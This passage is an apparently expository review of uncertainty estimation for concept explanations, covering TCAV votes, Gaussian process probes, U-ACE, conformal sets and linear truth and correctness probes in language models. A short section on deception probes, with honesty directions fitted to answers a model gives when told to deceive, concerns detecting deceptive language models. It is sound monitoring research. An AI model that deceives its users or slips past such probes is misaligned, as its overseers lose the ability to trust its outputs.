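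The experiment used Brier scores to judge the votes. Computing a Brier score requires a correct answer for every image, which here is the underlying sign of the image's sensitivity. Nobody can observe that sign for real images, so the experiment used two reference directions to supply it. The pooled direction compares all images that have an attribute with all images that lack it. The species-balanced direction gives each species equal weight, so that an attribute's direction depends less on which species have it most often.

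Calibration depends on which of the two directions defines the right answer. The derivation of $\alpha^\dagger$ uses the direction that sampling would reach with unlimited examples. If the analyst samples from the pooled collection, this is the pooled direction, and the probabilities are for the signs it gives. Suppose the species-balanced direction gives the opposite sign for one image in ten. As the budget grows, the votes approach 0 and 1, and the Brier score against the pooled direction approaches zero. Against the species-balanced direction, the score approaches 0.10 because the votes are nearly certain but wrong for one image in ten.

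More examples can make calibration against the balanced direction worse. If they raise a wrong vote from 0.6 to 0.95 on an image where the directions disagree, its squared error rises from 0.36 to 0.90. An analyst who wants to know about a red bill in any species should also balance the species among the examples, so that the CAV matches the direction the question is about.

### One large run or several modest ones

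The two papers give opposite advice on how to spend a fixed number of examples.

| | Wenkmann and Garreau | Schnoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| For a stable CAV | One run with as many references as possible, using the difference of means | One run with all the examples |
| For a stable score | Several runs of modest size, with the hard votes averaged | One run with all the examples and a soft vote |
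| Main cost | More fitting; scores closer to 0.5 | A need to choose α and estimate the noise |

The two papers agree on the CAV itself, which matters when someone wants to repair or steer a network with it. They disagree only about the score, and much of the disagreement comes from how they treat the vote. Wenkmann and Garreau keep the hard vote, so averaging is the obvious way to reduce the instability caused by borderline images. Schnoor and colleagues remove the jump at zero, which leaves less reason to accept noisier CAVs.

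The case for one large run assumes that the noise in the CAV shrinks as $1/N$, which holds better for the difference of means than for the SVM. Where the SVM's noise has a floor caused by the optimiser, averaging repeated fits lowers that floor, but a larger sample does not. If $\tau$ covers only the sampling noise, the floor also miscalibrates the votes. In that case, if half of the variance in $S$ comes from the optimiser, a neutral image will get a vote above 0.9 in 18 per cent of analyses instead of 10 per cent. With an SVM it is therefore safer to estimate $\tau$ from repeated fits.

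The papers also differ in which examples they divide among the runs. Schnoor and colleagues split both the concept examples and the references. Kim and colleagues, like Wenkmann and Garreau, split only the references and use all the concept examples in every run. With 50 concept images and 500 equally variable references, five runs would get 100 references each. If the concept images are also split, 10 to a run, the noise in each CAV is 2.2 times that of a single run on all the data. If every run uses all 50 concept images, the noise is 1.2 times as large, and the image in the worked case scores 0.80 instead of the 0.67 it gets when they are split.

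Reusing the concept images avoids most of the underconfidence, but the runs then share the error from those images. For a neutral image, the variance of the five-run vote across analysts who each collect their own concept images is 0.14, compared with the 0.05 that the $1/s$ law gives for independent runs. The variance would stay above 0.11 with any number of runs of this size.

A single run takes less computing time than several, but the difference is too small to decide the choice on its own. In Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, doubling the number of runs at a fixed budget took about 1.5 times as long. The earlier version of *α-TCAV* reports a timing test on ResNet-50 with three texture concepts and a budget of 1,000 examples, in which one soft score took about two seconds and 50 runs took about eleven.

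In the same test, the hard vote used only 50 examples at every budget, while the soft votes used all of them. As the budget grew, the variance of the soft votes fell as $1/N$ and that of the hard vote stayed flat, as it would for any method that didn't use the extra examples. The comparison supports using the whole budget, but it gives little evidence of how much of the improvement comes from the softer vote.

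## Bayesian probes and explanations with error bars

α-TCAV's calibrated vote is a probability about the sign of a sensitivity score. A linear concept probe outputs the probability that an image shows the concept, and a value of 0.5 can mean either a fuzzy concept or too few examples. More examples would leave the output at 0.5 if the concept is fuzzy, but would otherwise probably move it.

A single classifier gives one probability per image, so it can't distinguish a fuzzy concept from a lack of examples. Wang and colleagues replace it with a probability distribution over linear classifiers. When the average probability for an image is 0.5, the spread shows which is the case. If almost all of the classifiers give a probability near 0.5, the concept is fuzzy for that image. If half give nearly 0 and half nearly 1, there are too few examples to determine whether the concept applies.

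### From a Beta prior to a distribution over probes

Their method, Gaussian process probes (GPP), requires a network's activations and some labelled examples, but not gradients or the network's training data. Let $g(a)$ be the probability of "striped" that a classifier drawn from the distribution assigns to activation $a$. Before any examples are used, $g(a)$ follows a Beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown number between 0 and 1, with both parameters equal to $\epsilon$. An $\epsilon$ below 1 puts most of the mass near 0 and 1, which suits concepts that are nearly always clearly present or clearly absent. An $\epsilon$ of 1 makes all probabilities equally likely, and larger values favour probabilities near 0.5.

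The analyst also sets the strength $s$, the weight of one label. At the activation of the example itself, the update is

$$\text{Beta}(\epsilon,\epsilon)\ \to\ \begin{cases}\text{Beta}(\epsilon+s,\ \epsilon) & \text{for a positive example}\\ \text{Beta}(\epsilon,\ \epsilon+s) & \text{for a negative one}\end{cases}$$

In their experiments, Wang and colleagues use $\epsilon$ = 0.1 and $s$ = 5.

To carry the evidence over to similar images, GPP builds $g$ from two random functions, one for evidence in favour of the concept and one for evidence against it:

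$$g(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f(a)}}, \qquad f(a) = f_\alpha(a) - f_\beta(a)$$

Both are Gaussian processes, which means that their values at any set of activations follow a joint normal distribution. A Beta parameter of $\epsilon$ corresponds approximately to a normal distribution with mean $\mu = \log\epsilon - v/2$ and variance $v = \log(1 + 1/\epsilon)$. The covariance between the values at two activations comes from a "cosine kernel":

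$$k(a,a') = v\,\frac{a\cdot a' + 1}{\sqrt{(\lVert a\rVert^2+1)(\lVert a'\rVert^2+1)}}$$

Apart from the factor $v$, this is the cosine of the angle between the two activations after appending a 1 to each, so images with nearly parallel activations share nearly all their evidence. Every classifier in the distribution has a flat boundary, with the appended 1 acting as the intercept, so GPP is still a linear concept probe.

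A positive example enters the calculation as two noisy measurements. For $f_\alpha$, the measured value is $\log(\epsilon+s) - v'/2$ with noise variance $v' = \log(1 + 1/(\epsilon+s))$, which is small. For $f_\beta$, the measured value is simply the prior mean, with the larger noise variance $v$. A negative example swaps the two. If $A$ stands for the activations of all the examples, $y_\alpha$ for the values measured for $f_\alpha$, and $K_\alpha$ for the kernel values between examples with the noise variances added on the diagonal, then

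$$\mu_\alpha(a) = \mu + k(a,A)\,K_\alpha^{-1}(y_\alpha - \mu), \qquad k_\alpha(a) = v - k(a,A)\,K_\alpha^{-1}k(A,a)$$

are the updated mean and variance of $f_\alpha$. The same formulas hold for $f_\beta$. The difference $f$ is normal, with mean $\mu_\alpha - \mu_\beta$ and variance $k_\alpha + k_\beta$. Because the solution is exact, there is no optimiser and none of the dependence on random seeds that Martin found with SVMs.

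GPP reports three numbers for each image:

$$\text{judged probability} = \mathbb E[g(a)], \qquad \text{episteme} = -H[g(a)]$$

$$\text{alea} = \mathbb E\bigl[-g(a)\log g(a) - (1-g(a))\log(1-g(a))\bigr]$$

$H$ is the entropy of the distribution of $g(a)$, which is high when the classifiers' outputs vary widely. A high episteme therefore means that the examples leave little uncertainty about the probability. Alea is the uncertainty about the label that would remain if the probability were known. It ranges from 0, when every classifier is certain, to 0.69, when every classifier outputs 0.5.

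The classifier's weights also have a normal distribution, so GPP could in principle supply a CAV with error bars. These would be much wider than α-TCAV's. GPP's weights keep their full prior uncertainty in every direction at right angles to the examples, and 100 examples leave almost all directions unconstrained in the 401,408 dimensions of an early ResNet-50 layer. Schnoor and colleagues count only the variation that new draws of examples would cause. If a zebra image's gradient is mostly at right angles to the examples, the sign of its sensitivity could therefore be nearly certain under α-TCAV but almost undecided under GPP. Wang and colleagues use the distribution only to detect concepts and don't compute sensitivity scores.

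### The olive and the blicket

Wang and colleagues illustrate the outputs with pictures of olives. "Fruit" is a familiar concept with an unclear boundary. "Blicket" is an invented word, which a learner is taught using a picture of an olive in a martini glass. The probe must then judge whether an olive on a tree is also a blicket.

| Concept | Judged probability | Episteme | Alea |
|---|---|---|---|
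| Fruit | 57% | 2.3 | 0.63 |
| Blicket | 91% | 0.49 | 0.22 |

The result for fruit is close to the 60 per cent of people who call an olive a fruit. The result for blicket is odd because the probe gives 91 per cent with an episteme that Wang and colleagues describe as very uncertain. They consider probabilities near 0 or 1 irrational at low episteme, and the person in their example is only about 60 per cent sure.

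The 91 per cent follows from the prior. An $\epsilon$ of 0.1 encodes the assumption that concepts are crisp, and a strength of 5 makes one label count five times. A single positive example therefore turns Beta(0.1, 0.1) into Beta(5.1, 0.1), whose mean is 98 per cent. The next table applies the full formulas to one positive example and a new image at various cosine similarities to that example.

| Cosine with the example | Judged probability | Episteme |
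|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 94% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 81% | 0.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.05 |

Wang and colleagues show the same effect with photographs and CoCa, a large network trained on images and captions. After one picture of a rabbit, the judged probability for another rabbit was 0.96. Adding a dog as a negative example lowered it to 0.6, which suggests the network's activations for rabbits and dogs are close together. If the analyst had chosen a flat prior and a strength of 1, one identical example would have given about 0.62, close to the human figure for the blicket.

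The published mean of 0.91 and episteme of 0.49 can't both follow from the published formulas, because the most spread-out distribution between 0 and 1 with that mean has an episteme of about 1.4. Wang and colleagues may have computed this entry differently. For instance, when they look for unfamiliar images, they replace episteme with the negative variance of $f$.

The same arithmetic weakens their rule. If the mean is 0.99, the episteme is at least 3.6 regardless of the evidence. One identical example gives 3.2, which is higher than the 2.3 for fruit, even though 2.3 means the probability of "fruit" is known to within about 2.5 percentage points. Episteme therefore rises with more extreme judgements as well as with more evidence. The variance of $f$ is a better guide to the amount of evidence because it doesn't shrink merely because the probability is close to 1.

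### Small samples and noisy labels

Most of the tests used 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated images of one object in a coloured room. Wang and colleagues trained three small networks, one on shape, size and colour labels, one on shape and size only, and one on colours only. They then probed each network for colours, sizes and shapes. GPP ranked new images about as well as ordinary linear probes and SVMs did, and about ten examples were enough for the colour concepts. The network trained only on shape and size represented colour well, because colour was the only cue that separated the object from its background.

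The noise test is closer to GPP's purpose. Wang and colleagues kept each positive label with a probability of 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 and otherwise changed it to negative. A good probe should then give the originally positive images that same probability of being positive. They compared GPP with an ensemble of 100 logistic regressions, each fitted to a bootstrap sample (a set of the same size drawn with replacement from the examples). GPP's estimated probabilities correlated more strongly with the true ones than the ensemble's did at every sample size.

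When the true probability was 0.5, the ensemble gave about half the images a probability above 0.8 and the rest a probability below 0.2. These extreme values first appeared at eight examples. The outputs had the right average, but nearly all of them were individually wrong. A linear classifier with many dimensions can fit almost any labelling of a few points, so the 100 refits probably all reproduced the same accidental labels.

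When only a quarter of the positive labels remained, GPP still ranked the images almost perfectly, but only about half of its yes-or-no answers matched the original labels. This behavior is correct, since an estimated probability near 0.25 counts as a "no".

Correlation is a weak test, however, because outputs can rise and fall with the truth without matching it. Suppose many examples share one activation and 75 per cent of them are positive. With $\epsilon$ = 0.1 and $s$ = 5, the judged probability settles at 69 per cent, however many examples are added. If 60 per cent are positive, it settles at 57 per cent, which happens to be the figure for fruit. Over the four noise levels of the test, these limits would still have a correlation of 0.99 with the truth. The flat prior with a strength of 1 gives a less confident estimate after one example but a less accurate one in the long run. Its limit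 is 60 per cent when 75 per cent of the examples are positive.

The error bars do worse than the averages in this special case. Because each label counts five times, the distribution narrows too fast. With 40 labels and a true rate of 75 per cent, the central 95 per cent of the distribution contains the true rate in only about a third of draws. Real examples have varied activations, so their intervals could be better or worse. Finding out would require a coverage test, which measures how often an interval with a stated probability contains the right answer. Wang and colleagues didn't run one.

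The GPP paper tests whether the probe recognises inputs unlike its examples. On 3D Shapes, the probe had to separate 1,024 ordinary images from 1,024 images of random pixels. The ImageNet tests, run on ResNet-50 and CoCa, used ten pairs of animal groups, such as cats and dogs, and mixed 128 photographs of the animals with 128 noise images. GPP performed about as well as the best rival method on each task, though it wasn't always first. Random pixels are easy to detect, however. An analyst who fits "striped" to fabrics and applies it to wildlife would need the probe to detect a much subtler change, which these tests don't include.

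### U-ACE: many concepts at once

GPP probes for one concept at a time. Analysts often want to know which of several hundred concepts account for a network's output, and can't collect examples for each. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) proposed a method for this, U-ACE, in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*. U-ACE takes the concepts as words and replaces labelled examples with CLIP, a model that compares pictures with captions. A NeurIPS workshop version, *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware*, attributes the instability of earlier explanations to estimators that don't model noise.

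For an image and a concept, let $\theta$ be the angle between CLIP's vector for the image and its vector for the word. The cosine of $\theta$ measures how strongly CLIP sees the concept in the image. U-ACE then searches the explained network's activations for the direction whose values across many images best match CLIP's. Let $\alpha$ be the angle that remains between the two lists of values. It is small if the network encodes the concept as CLIP does, and close to 90 degrees if no direction fits. The concept's activation in the image gets the mean and error

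$$m = \cos\theta\cos\alpha, \qquad s = \sin\theta\sin\alpha$$

These follow from the cosine addition formula. If the true angle can differ from $\theta$ by up to $\alpha$ in either direction, it lies between $\theta-\alpha$ and $\theta+\alpha$, and its cosine lies between $m-s$ and $m+s$. A poor match lowers the mean $m$ and widens the range around it. When $\theta+\alpha$ exceeds 90 degrees, the error $s$ is larger than the mean.

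U-ACE next explains the network's output $y$ as a weighted sum of the concept activations. An error of $s_k$ in the activation of concept $k$ causes an error of $w_k s_k$ in the sum, so a large weight on an uncertain concept is risky. The prior for each weight is therefore a normal distribution around zero that is narrower the larger the concept's average error $\bar s_k$. In terms of a regression, the most probable weights minimise

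$$\sum_i \bigl(y_i - w\cdot m(x_i)\bigr)^2 + \lambda\sum_k \bar s_k^{\,2}\, w_k^2$$

Ordinary ridge regression penalises all weights equally, whereas here the penalty on each concept's weight is proportional to that concept's squared error. The posterior distribution also gives an error bar for every weight.

A regression with a single concept shows the size of the effect. Let $\theta$ be 60 degrees in every image and $\lambda$ be the number of images.

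| Angle α | Mean m | Error s | Share of the ordinary weight that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.49 | 0.15 | 91% |
| 45° | 0.35 | 0.61 | 25% |
| 80° | 0.09 | 0.85 | 1% |

The lower mean has this effect only because of the penalty on the error. At 80 degrees the lower mean makes the activation about six times smaller, and an ordinary regression, without that penalty, would compensate by making the weight six times larger.

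### Why long lists of concepts mislead ordinary regression

With a finite set of images, the estimated weight of an irrelevant concept is never exactly zero, and the longer the list of concepts, the more likely it is that an irrelevant one gets a large weight by chance. Suppose each irrelevant concept has a 1 per cent chance of getting a larger weight than the concept that really matters. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is 10 per cent for ten irrelevant concepts, 63 per cent for 100 and 99 per cent for 500. When there are as many concepts as images, a regression can usually reproduce the outputs exactly, whatever the concepts are. Piratla and colleagues show in a formal analysis that ordinary regression is increasingly likely to pick irrelevant concepts as their number grows, while U-ACE's prior suppresses those that the network doesn't encode.

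U-ACE's uncertainty reflects only how well the network's activations express a concept, not whether the network uses it. In an earlier example, a network encoded colour perfectly but ignored it when recognising zebras. Colour would have a small $\alpha$, a small error and hardly any penalty, so U-ACE would treat it much as ordinary regression does. If colour also correlated with the class in the images, the regression could give it a substantial weight with a narrow error bar.

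Piratla and colleagues report that modelling the noise improved the explanations in controlled tests where they knew the right answer. These tests included images with an added tag and lists padded with nuisance concepts. On real photographs with off-the-shelf networks, U-ACE recovered relevant concepts from a bank of thousands. But TCAV did best on a dataset of birds, perhaps because fine details of plumage are harder to capture through CLIP than through labelled examples.

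The method's largest assumption is that CLIP is accurate. The formula treats $\theta$ as exact, so the error bar may not reflect the error if CLIP misrepresents a word. *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (Baumann, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses this gap, which U-ACE had left for future work. It fits an approximate Bayesian posterior to the last layers of models such as CLIP, without retraining them, and derives an uncertainty for each cosine similarity. These estimates improved the models' calibration on several classification benchmarks. Using them in U-ACE would account for uncertainty in $\theta$ as well as $\alpha$.

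The quantity $s$ is half the width of a range of possible cosines, so it isn't naturally a standard deviation either. Treating it as the scale of a normal error is a modelling choice. Like Wang and colleagues, Piratla and colleagues report no coverage test of their error bars.

### Refitting as a measure of uncertainty

A simpler way to get an error bar is to refit the explanation many times with different random choices and measure the spread. Piratla and colleagues found that this measured the uncertainty of concepts poorly. A likely reason is that some direction always matches CLIP's values best, even if the match is bad. Refitting on nearly the same images gives roughly that direction each time, so the spread is small while $\alpha$ is large.

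The bootstrap ensemble in the 3D Shapes test failed in a similar way, because its members agreed about random labels. In both cases the refits share an error, and their spread can only show errors that differ between them. The spread across multiple TCAV runs can also miss shared errors when every run uses the same striped pictures.

*FADO* (2026), which estimates the features that cause an outcome, measured how far such intervals fall short by testing bootstrap intervals on simulated systems whose true effects were known. An interval labelled 95 per cent should contain the true effect 95 per cent of the time.

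| Simulated system | Coverage of "95%" intervals |
|---|---|
| Linear, data determine the causes | 82% |
| Linear, data don't determine the causes | 39% |
| Hidden confounder | 72% |
| Neural network | 56% |
| Mixture | 65% |

Coverage in the second row was only 25 per cent for the features that really were causes. In that row, several causal accounts fit the data equally well, which resampling can't reveal. The intervals were still useful for ranking, as the rank correlation between their width and the size of the actual error was 0.66 to 0.89. Analysts can reasonably use a bootstrap spread to decide which results to check first, but they shouldn't read it as a probability without a test like this one.

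### Learning ambiguity from people who disagree

Ensembles also seem to miss fuzziness. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) studies concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of concepts and then derive the final answer from them. Its system, CREDENCE, attaches five different concept predictors to one language model. The lowest and highest of the five probabilities form an interval, and the variance among them measures epistemic uncertainty. To measure aleatory uncertainty, a separate output is trained to predict how much annotators disagree about each concept in a text.

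On the restaurant reviews of CEBaB, CREDENCE's separate output had a correlation of 0.785 with the share of annotators who marked an aspect as "unknown". The correlation was 0.356 both for the best rival method, an ensemble, and for CREDENCE without the separate output. A variant that learned ambiguity without any annotator labels reached 0.523. Epistemic uncertainty was a weaker signal. Its correlation with the model's mistakes was 0.287, compared with 0.189 for the ensemble.

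The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. When epistemic uncertainty was high and aleatory uncertainty was low, the model was right in 57 per cent of cases, and Mukherjee and colleagues suggest collecting more data. When epistemic uncertainty was low and aleatory uncertainty was high, it was right in 86 per cent of cases, slightly more often than when both were low.

But an "unknown" label doesn't always mean that the concept is fuzzy. Annotators chose it for about 75 per cent of the labels for noise and 25 per cent of those for food, most likely because many reviews never mention noise. If five people all mark noise as unknown, they agree completely. The output may therefore partly reflect whether a review mentions the aspect at all, which is much easier to detect than whether readers would interpret the same words differently.

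The intervals have no stated coverage either. If the five predictors were interchangeable, the range of their outputs would contain a sixth predictor's output two thirds of the time, but there would be no guarantee of how often it contained the true probability.

### Sets and tests with guarantees

Conformal prediction gives each image a set of possible labels and, without needing a prior, guarantees a minimum rate at which these sets contain the correct label. The analyst sets aside labelled calibration examples and scores each by one minus the probability that the model gave to its correct label. With 99 such examples and a target of 90 per cent, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If the cut-off is 0.7, a new image gets every label with a probability of at least 0.3. An image with a probability of 0.9 for "striped" gets only that label, while one with 0.5 gets both "striped" and "not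 striped". If the calibration examples and the new images are exchangeable, as independent draws from one source are, the set contains the correct label at least 90 per cent of the time. Confident mistakes on the calibration examples raise the cut-off, which makes the sets larger.

*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) extends this to models that predict concepts and then reason with fixed rules. In one task, a model recognises two handwritten digits and adds them. The method builds a set of possible digit pairs and a set of possible sums, then deletes the pairs whose sum is not in the second set and the sums that no remaining pair produces. A single pass makes the two sets consistent. If the rule is right and the sets originally contained the correct pair and the correct sum, both remain.

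The guarantee is harder to achieve with many concepts. The simplest way to cover ten concepts jointly with 90 per cent probability is to cover each with 99 per cent probability. That takes at least 99 calibration examples per concept, because with fewer the set has to include every label. Bortolotti and colleagues avoid these stricter requirements for each concept by using e-values, a different way of measuring statistical evidence.

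The basic calibration step would also work for an ordinary linear concept probe, but a TCAV concept with 50 pictures leaves few to spare for calibration. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a probe could be right for 99 per cent of fabrics and 70 per cent of animals and still meet its target. A prediction set with both labels is as ambiguous as an output of 0.5, because either could mean that the concept is fuzzy or that the image is unfamiliar.

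The methods above estimate whether a concept is present. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) tests whether a concept influences the output, and replaces error bars with hypothesis tests in the form of a betting game. A bettor starts with one unit of money and bets, image by image, against the claim that the concept is unimportant. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5 per cent. The analyst can therefore stop and reject the claim as soon as the bettor reaches 20 units, without raising the false positive rate above 5 per cent. The method also limits the expected share of false findings when it tests many concepts. One version tests whether a concept matters once the others are known, which accounts for some confounding, but only by concepts the analyst has listed.

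### What coverage can be checked against

Coverage tests need a right answer, which is easier to find for some probes than for others. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) used a probe to predict the range of numbers that a language model would produce if asked repeatedly. Sampling the model gave the right answer, and the probe's 50, 90 and 95 per cent intervals matched the observed frequencies well. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) used Bayesian linear probes to predict whether a language model's answer is correct, which anyone can check with an answer key. Simpler, non-Bayesian probes also clearly beat the baseline, which was the model's own highest output probability, so the improvement over it didn't depend on the Bayesian part.

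There is no ground truth for the sign of an underlying sensitivity, but an analyst with thousands of labelled images could approximate one. They could fit a direction to all the images, refit it on random sets of 50, and count how often the error bars from the small sets contain the value from the full set. This would test the error bars against sampling noise only, since the direction fitted to the full set can still represent the wrong concept.

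Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, show that a Bayesian method can find strong evidence and still leave much unresolved. They studied how three language models represent quantities in two-digit addition and multiplication, such as digits and carries. For each combination of model, task, layer, quantity and preprocessing, they asked which geometric shape the activations form. They accepted a shape only if the data were at least about 150 times more probable under it than under a simple smooth curve, after averaging over a prior on the shape's size and orientation. This averaging penalises shapes flexible enough to fit anything.

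They then removed the directions of related quantities and fitted the shapes again. They attributed a shape to the quantity itself only if the evidence for it increased, which happened in 19 per cent of 1,330 cases. In the rest, they attributed it to a related quantity. This criterion is strict. For example, the last digit of a product depends entirely on the product of the factors' last digits, so its shape should fail almost by definition. Still, 89 per cent of the combinations without preprocessing passed the initial test of whether the quantity was readable at all, but only 46 of the 1,330 cases met all four of the paper's criteria, which also include an effect on the model's output.

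## Linear concept probes in language models

Researchers fit directions to the activations of language models as they do for image classifiers. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model common in this research, each activation has 4,096 numbers. Researchers usually use the last token's activation, because a token's activation can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones.

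For truth, the concept examples might be true sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", and the reference examples might be similar sentences that are false. For sentiment, the two sets might be favourable and unfavourable reviews. For honesty, they might be a model's answers when it is told to be honest and when it is told to deceive. Logistic regression or a difference of means then gives the direction. Wenkmann and Garreau found that, in text models too, such directions vary less when more reference examples are used.

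### Reading a concept and adding it

A probe reads a concept by turning an activation $a$ into a probability. Steering adds a multiple of a vector $v$ to the activation while the model is running:

$$\text{reading:}\quad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a+b)}} \qquad\qquad \text{steering:}\quad a \to a + \alpha v$$

Reading leaves the model's output unchanged, while steering shifts the activation that later layers use and so may change the output. TCAV's sensitivity score lies between the two because it leaves the activation alone but uses the gradient to predict the effect of a tiny shift.

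A direction can be good for detecting a concept but useless for steering the model. In the earlier example of a network that ignores colour, a colour probe can be perfect although adding the colour vector doesn't change the output. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore uses separate methods for detection and steering. It uses ridge regression to test whether a model's activations contain information about its accuracy on a question, measured in one version as the share of 50 sampled answers that are correct. It then uses steering vectors from contrasting prompts to change the confidence the model states.

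### What the probe could have learned by itself

A probe with enough capacity can learn almost any labelling from activations that identify the input. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared the accuracy of probes on two tasks, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them word by word. They call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity.

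| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network gains only 0.1 points on the real task but is much better at memorising. Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. ELMo's first layer gave the linear probe slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

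Even the linear probe got 71 per cent of the random labels right, partly because ELMo's activations make words easy to tell apart. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports this problem with a method that probes a model through prompts. The method scored 74 per cent on a control task, which would have made it the least selective of the methods compared, although another test had indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't encode random labels.

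Many researchers now use a simpler control, the shuffled labels from the first section. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) applied this control to probes that tell correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions. They studied four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. With shuffled training labels, the average AUC on new questions was 0.49, where 0.5 is chance. With the real labels, it was between 0.71 and 0.77, depending on the style of the text.

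Those real-label figures come from the best layer for each combination of model and style. Probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.56 at their best layers, so picking the best layer can make a worthless probe look slightly useful.

Mishra and colleagues' shuffled-label control can't establish their conclusion that the probes detect correctness rather than spurious structure, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and every property of the text. If wrong answers tended to be longer, a probe for length would do well with the real labels and fall to chance with shuffled ones, just as a probe for correctness would.

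A control aimed at a particular shortcut is more informative. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position, so that position still helps predict the label but nothing else does. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 AUC for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model. They must therefore use some information besides position, though it could still be another shortcut.

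### Truth directions on new material

A truth probe can perfectly separate true from false statements in its own dataset but rank them in nearly reverse order in a closely related one. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". At layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC on the negated statements was close to 0, meaning the probes ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. A probe that detects whether the city and country match would behave this way, because a match makes the plain sentence true and the negated one false. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe generalised well to negated statements.

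Matching and truth are confounded in the probe dataset because they coincide in every plain statement. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, also report that not all language models have a consistent truth direction, and that more capable models show more consistency across negation.

Probes also do worse on harder tasks. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on claims about how many of two listed cities are in a given country. These probes had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities, although probes trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. A probe trained on single arithmetic operations did well on simple facts (0.96 at layer 25) but much worse on calculations with two or three operations.

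The prompt also affects the direction a probe finds. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without it. Differently worded questions gave similar directions, so asking for a judgement mattered more than the exact wording. The probes also lost accuracy when applied across prompts, sharply at some layers for simple facts and more consistently for the counting tasks. This loss strengthens the evidence for a real change, because sampling noise alone can lower cosine similarity. The study measured AUC and cosine similarity but not calibration.

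Mishra and colleagues tried to separate the causes of such failures. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, and paired each with a right and a wrong answer. A language model rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and casual internet prose. Probes trained on the textbook style had an average AUC of 0.775 on new questions in the same style. The table shows how much the AUC fell when one thing changed.

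| Change from training to test | Average fall in AUC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Another exam collection, MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Another exam collection, MedMCQA | 0.21 |

On MedMCQA, which contains Indian entrance exam questions, the probes were little better than chance, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.60. Rewriting 100 of its questions in MedQA's format without changing the answers made almost no difference (0.559 against 0.561). When the language model that had produced the training texts rewrote the answers too, the AUC rose to 0.73. The probes may therefore partly detect how that model words right and wrong answers. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the low AUCs on MedMCQA result from how the exam writers construct wrong answers, but they reached this explanation by eliminating other causes and did not test it directly.

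The order of the middle rows is uncertain because the figure for style uses the best layer for each style, while the figures for other collections use a layer fixed in advance. With other rules for choosing the layer, the drop from a change of style ranged from 0.08 to 0.16, so it could exceed the 0.12 for MMLU-medical.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, attribute 70.6 per cent of the variance in the performance of deception probes to the choice of the instruction pair used to create the training examples. Their best general probe raised the AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The second figure is optimistic because they chose the probes after seeing the results. However, tests on synthetic data suggested that a similar gain may be possible when the type of deception is known in advance.

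### Variation in steering vectors

A few hundred samples are often enough to make a steering vector fairly stable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computes steering vectors for 36 datasets, each as the average difference between paired activations. For most datasets, the vector from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector from the full set of 500 pairs, and the vector from 150 pairs had a similarity above 0.95.

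Two researchers with separate samples would agree less, because the 100 pairs are part of the 500 they are compared with. Let $\rho$ be the variance of a single pair's difference, summed over all coordinates and divided by the squared length of the true average difference. Then, approximately,

$$\cos(\text{subset of } n,\ \text{all } 500) = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho/500}{1+\rho/n}}, \qquad \cos(\text{two separate sets of } n) = \frac{1}{1+\rho/n}$$

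A similarity of 0.9 at 100 pairs implies a $\rho$ of about 31, so two separate sets of 100 pairs would have a similarity of only 0.76. With 250 pairs each, the study's default, the similarity would be 0.89.

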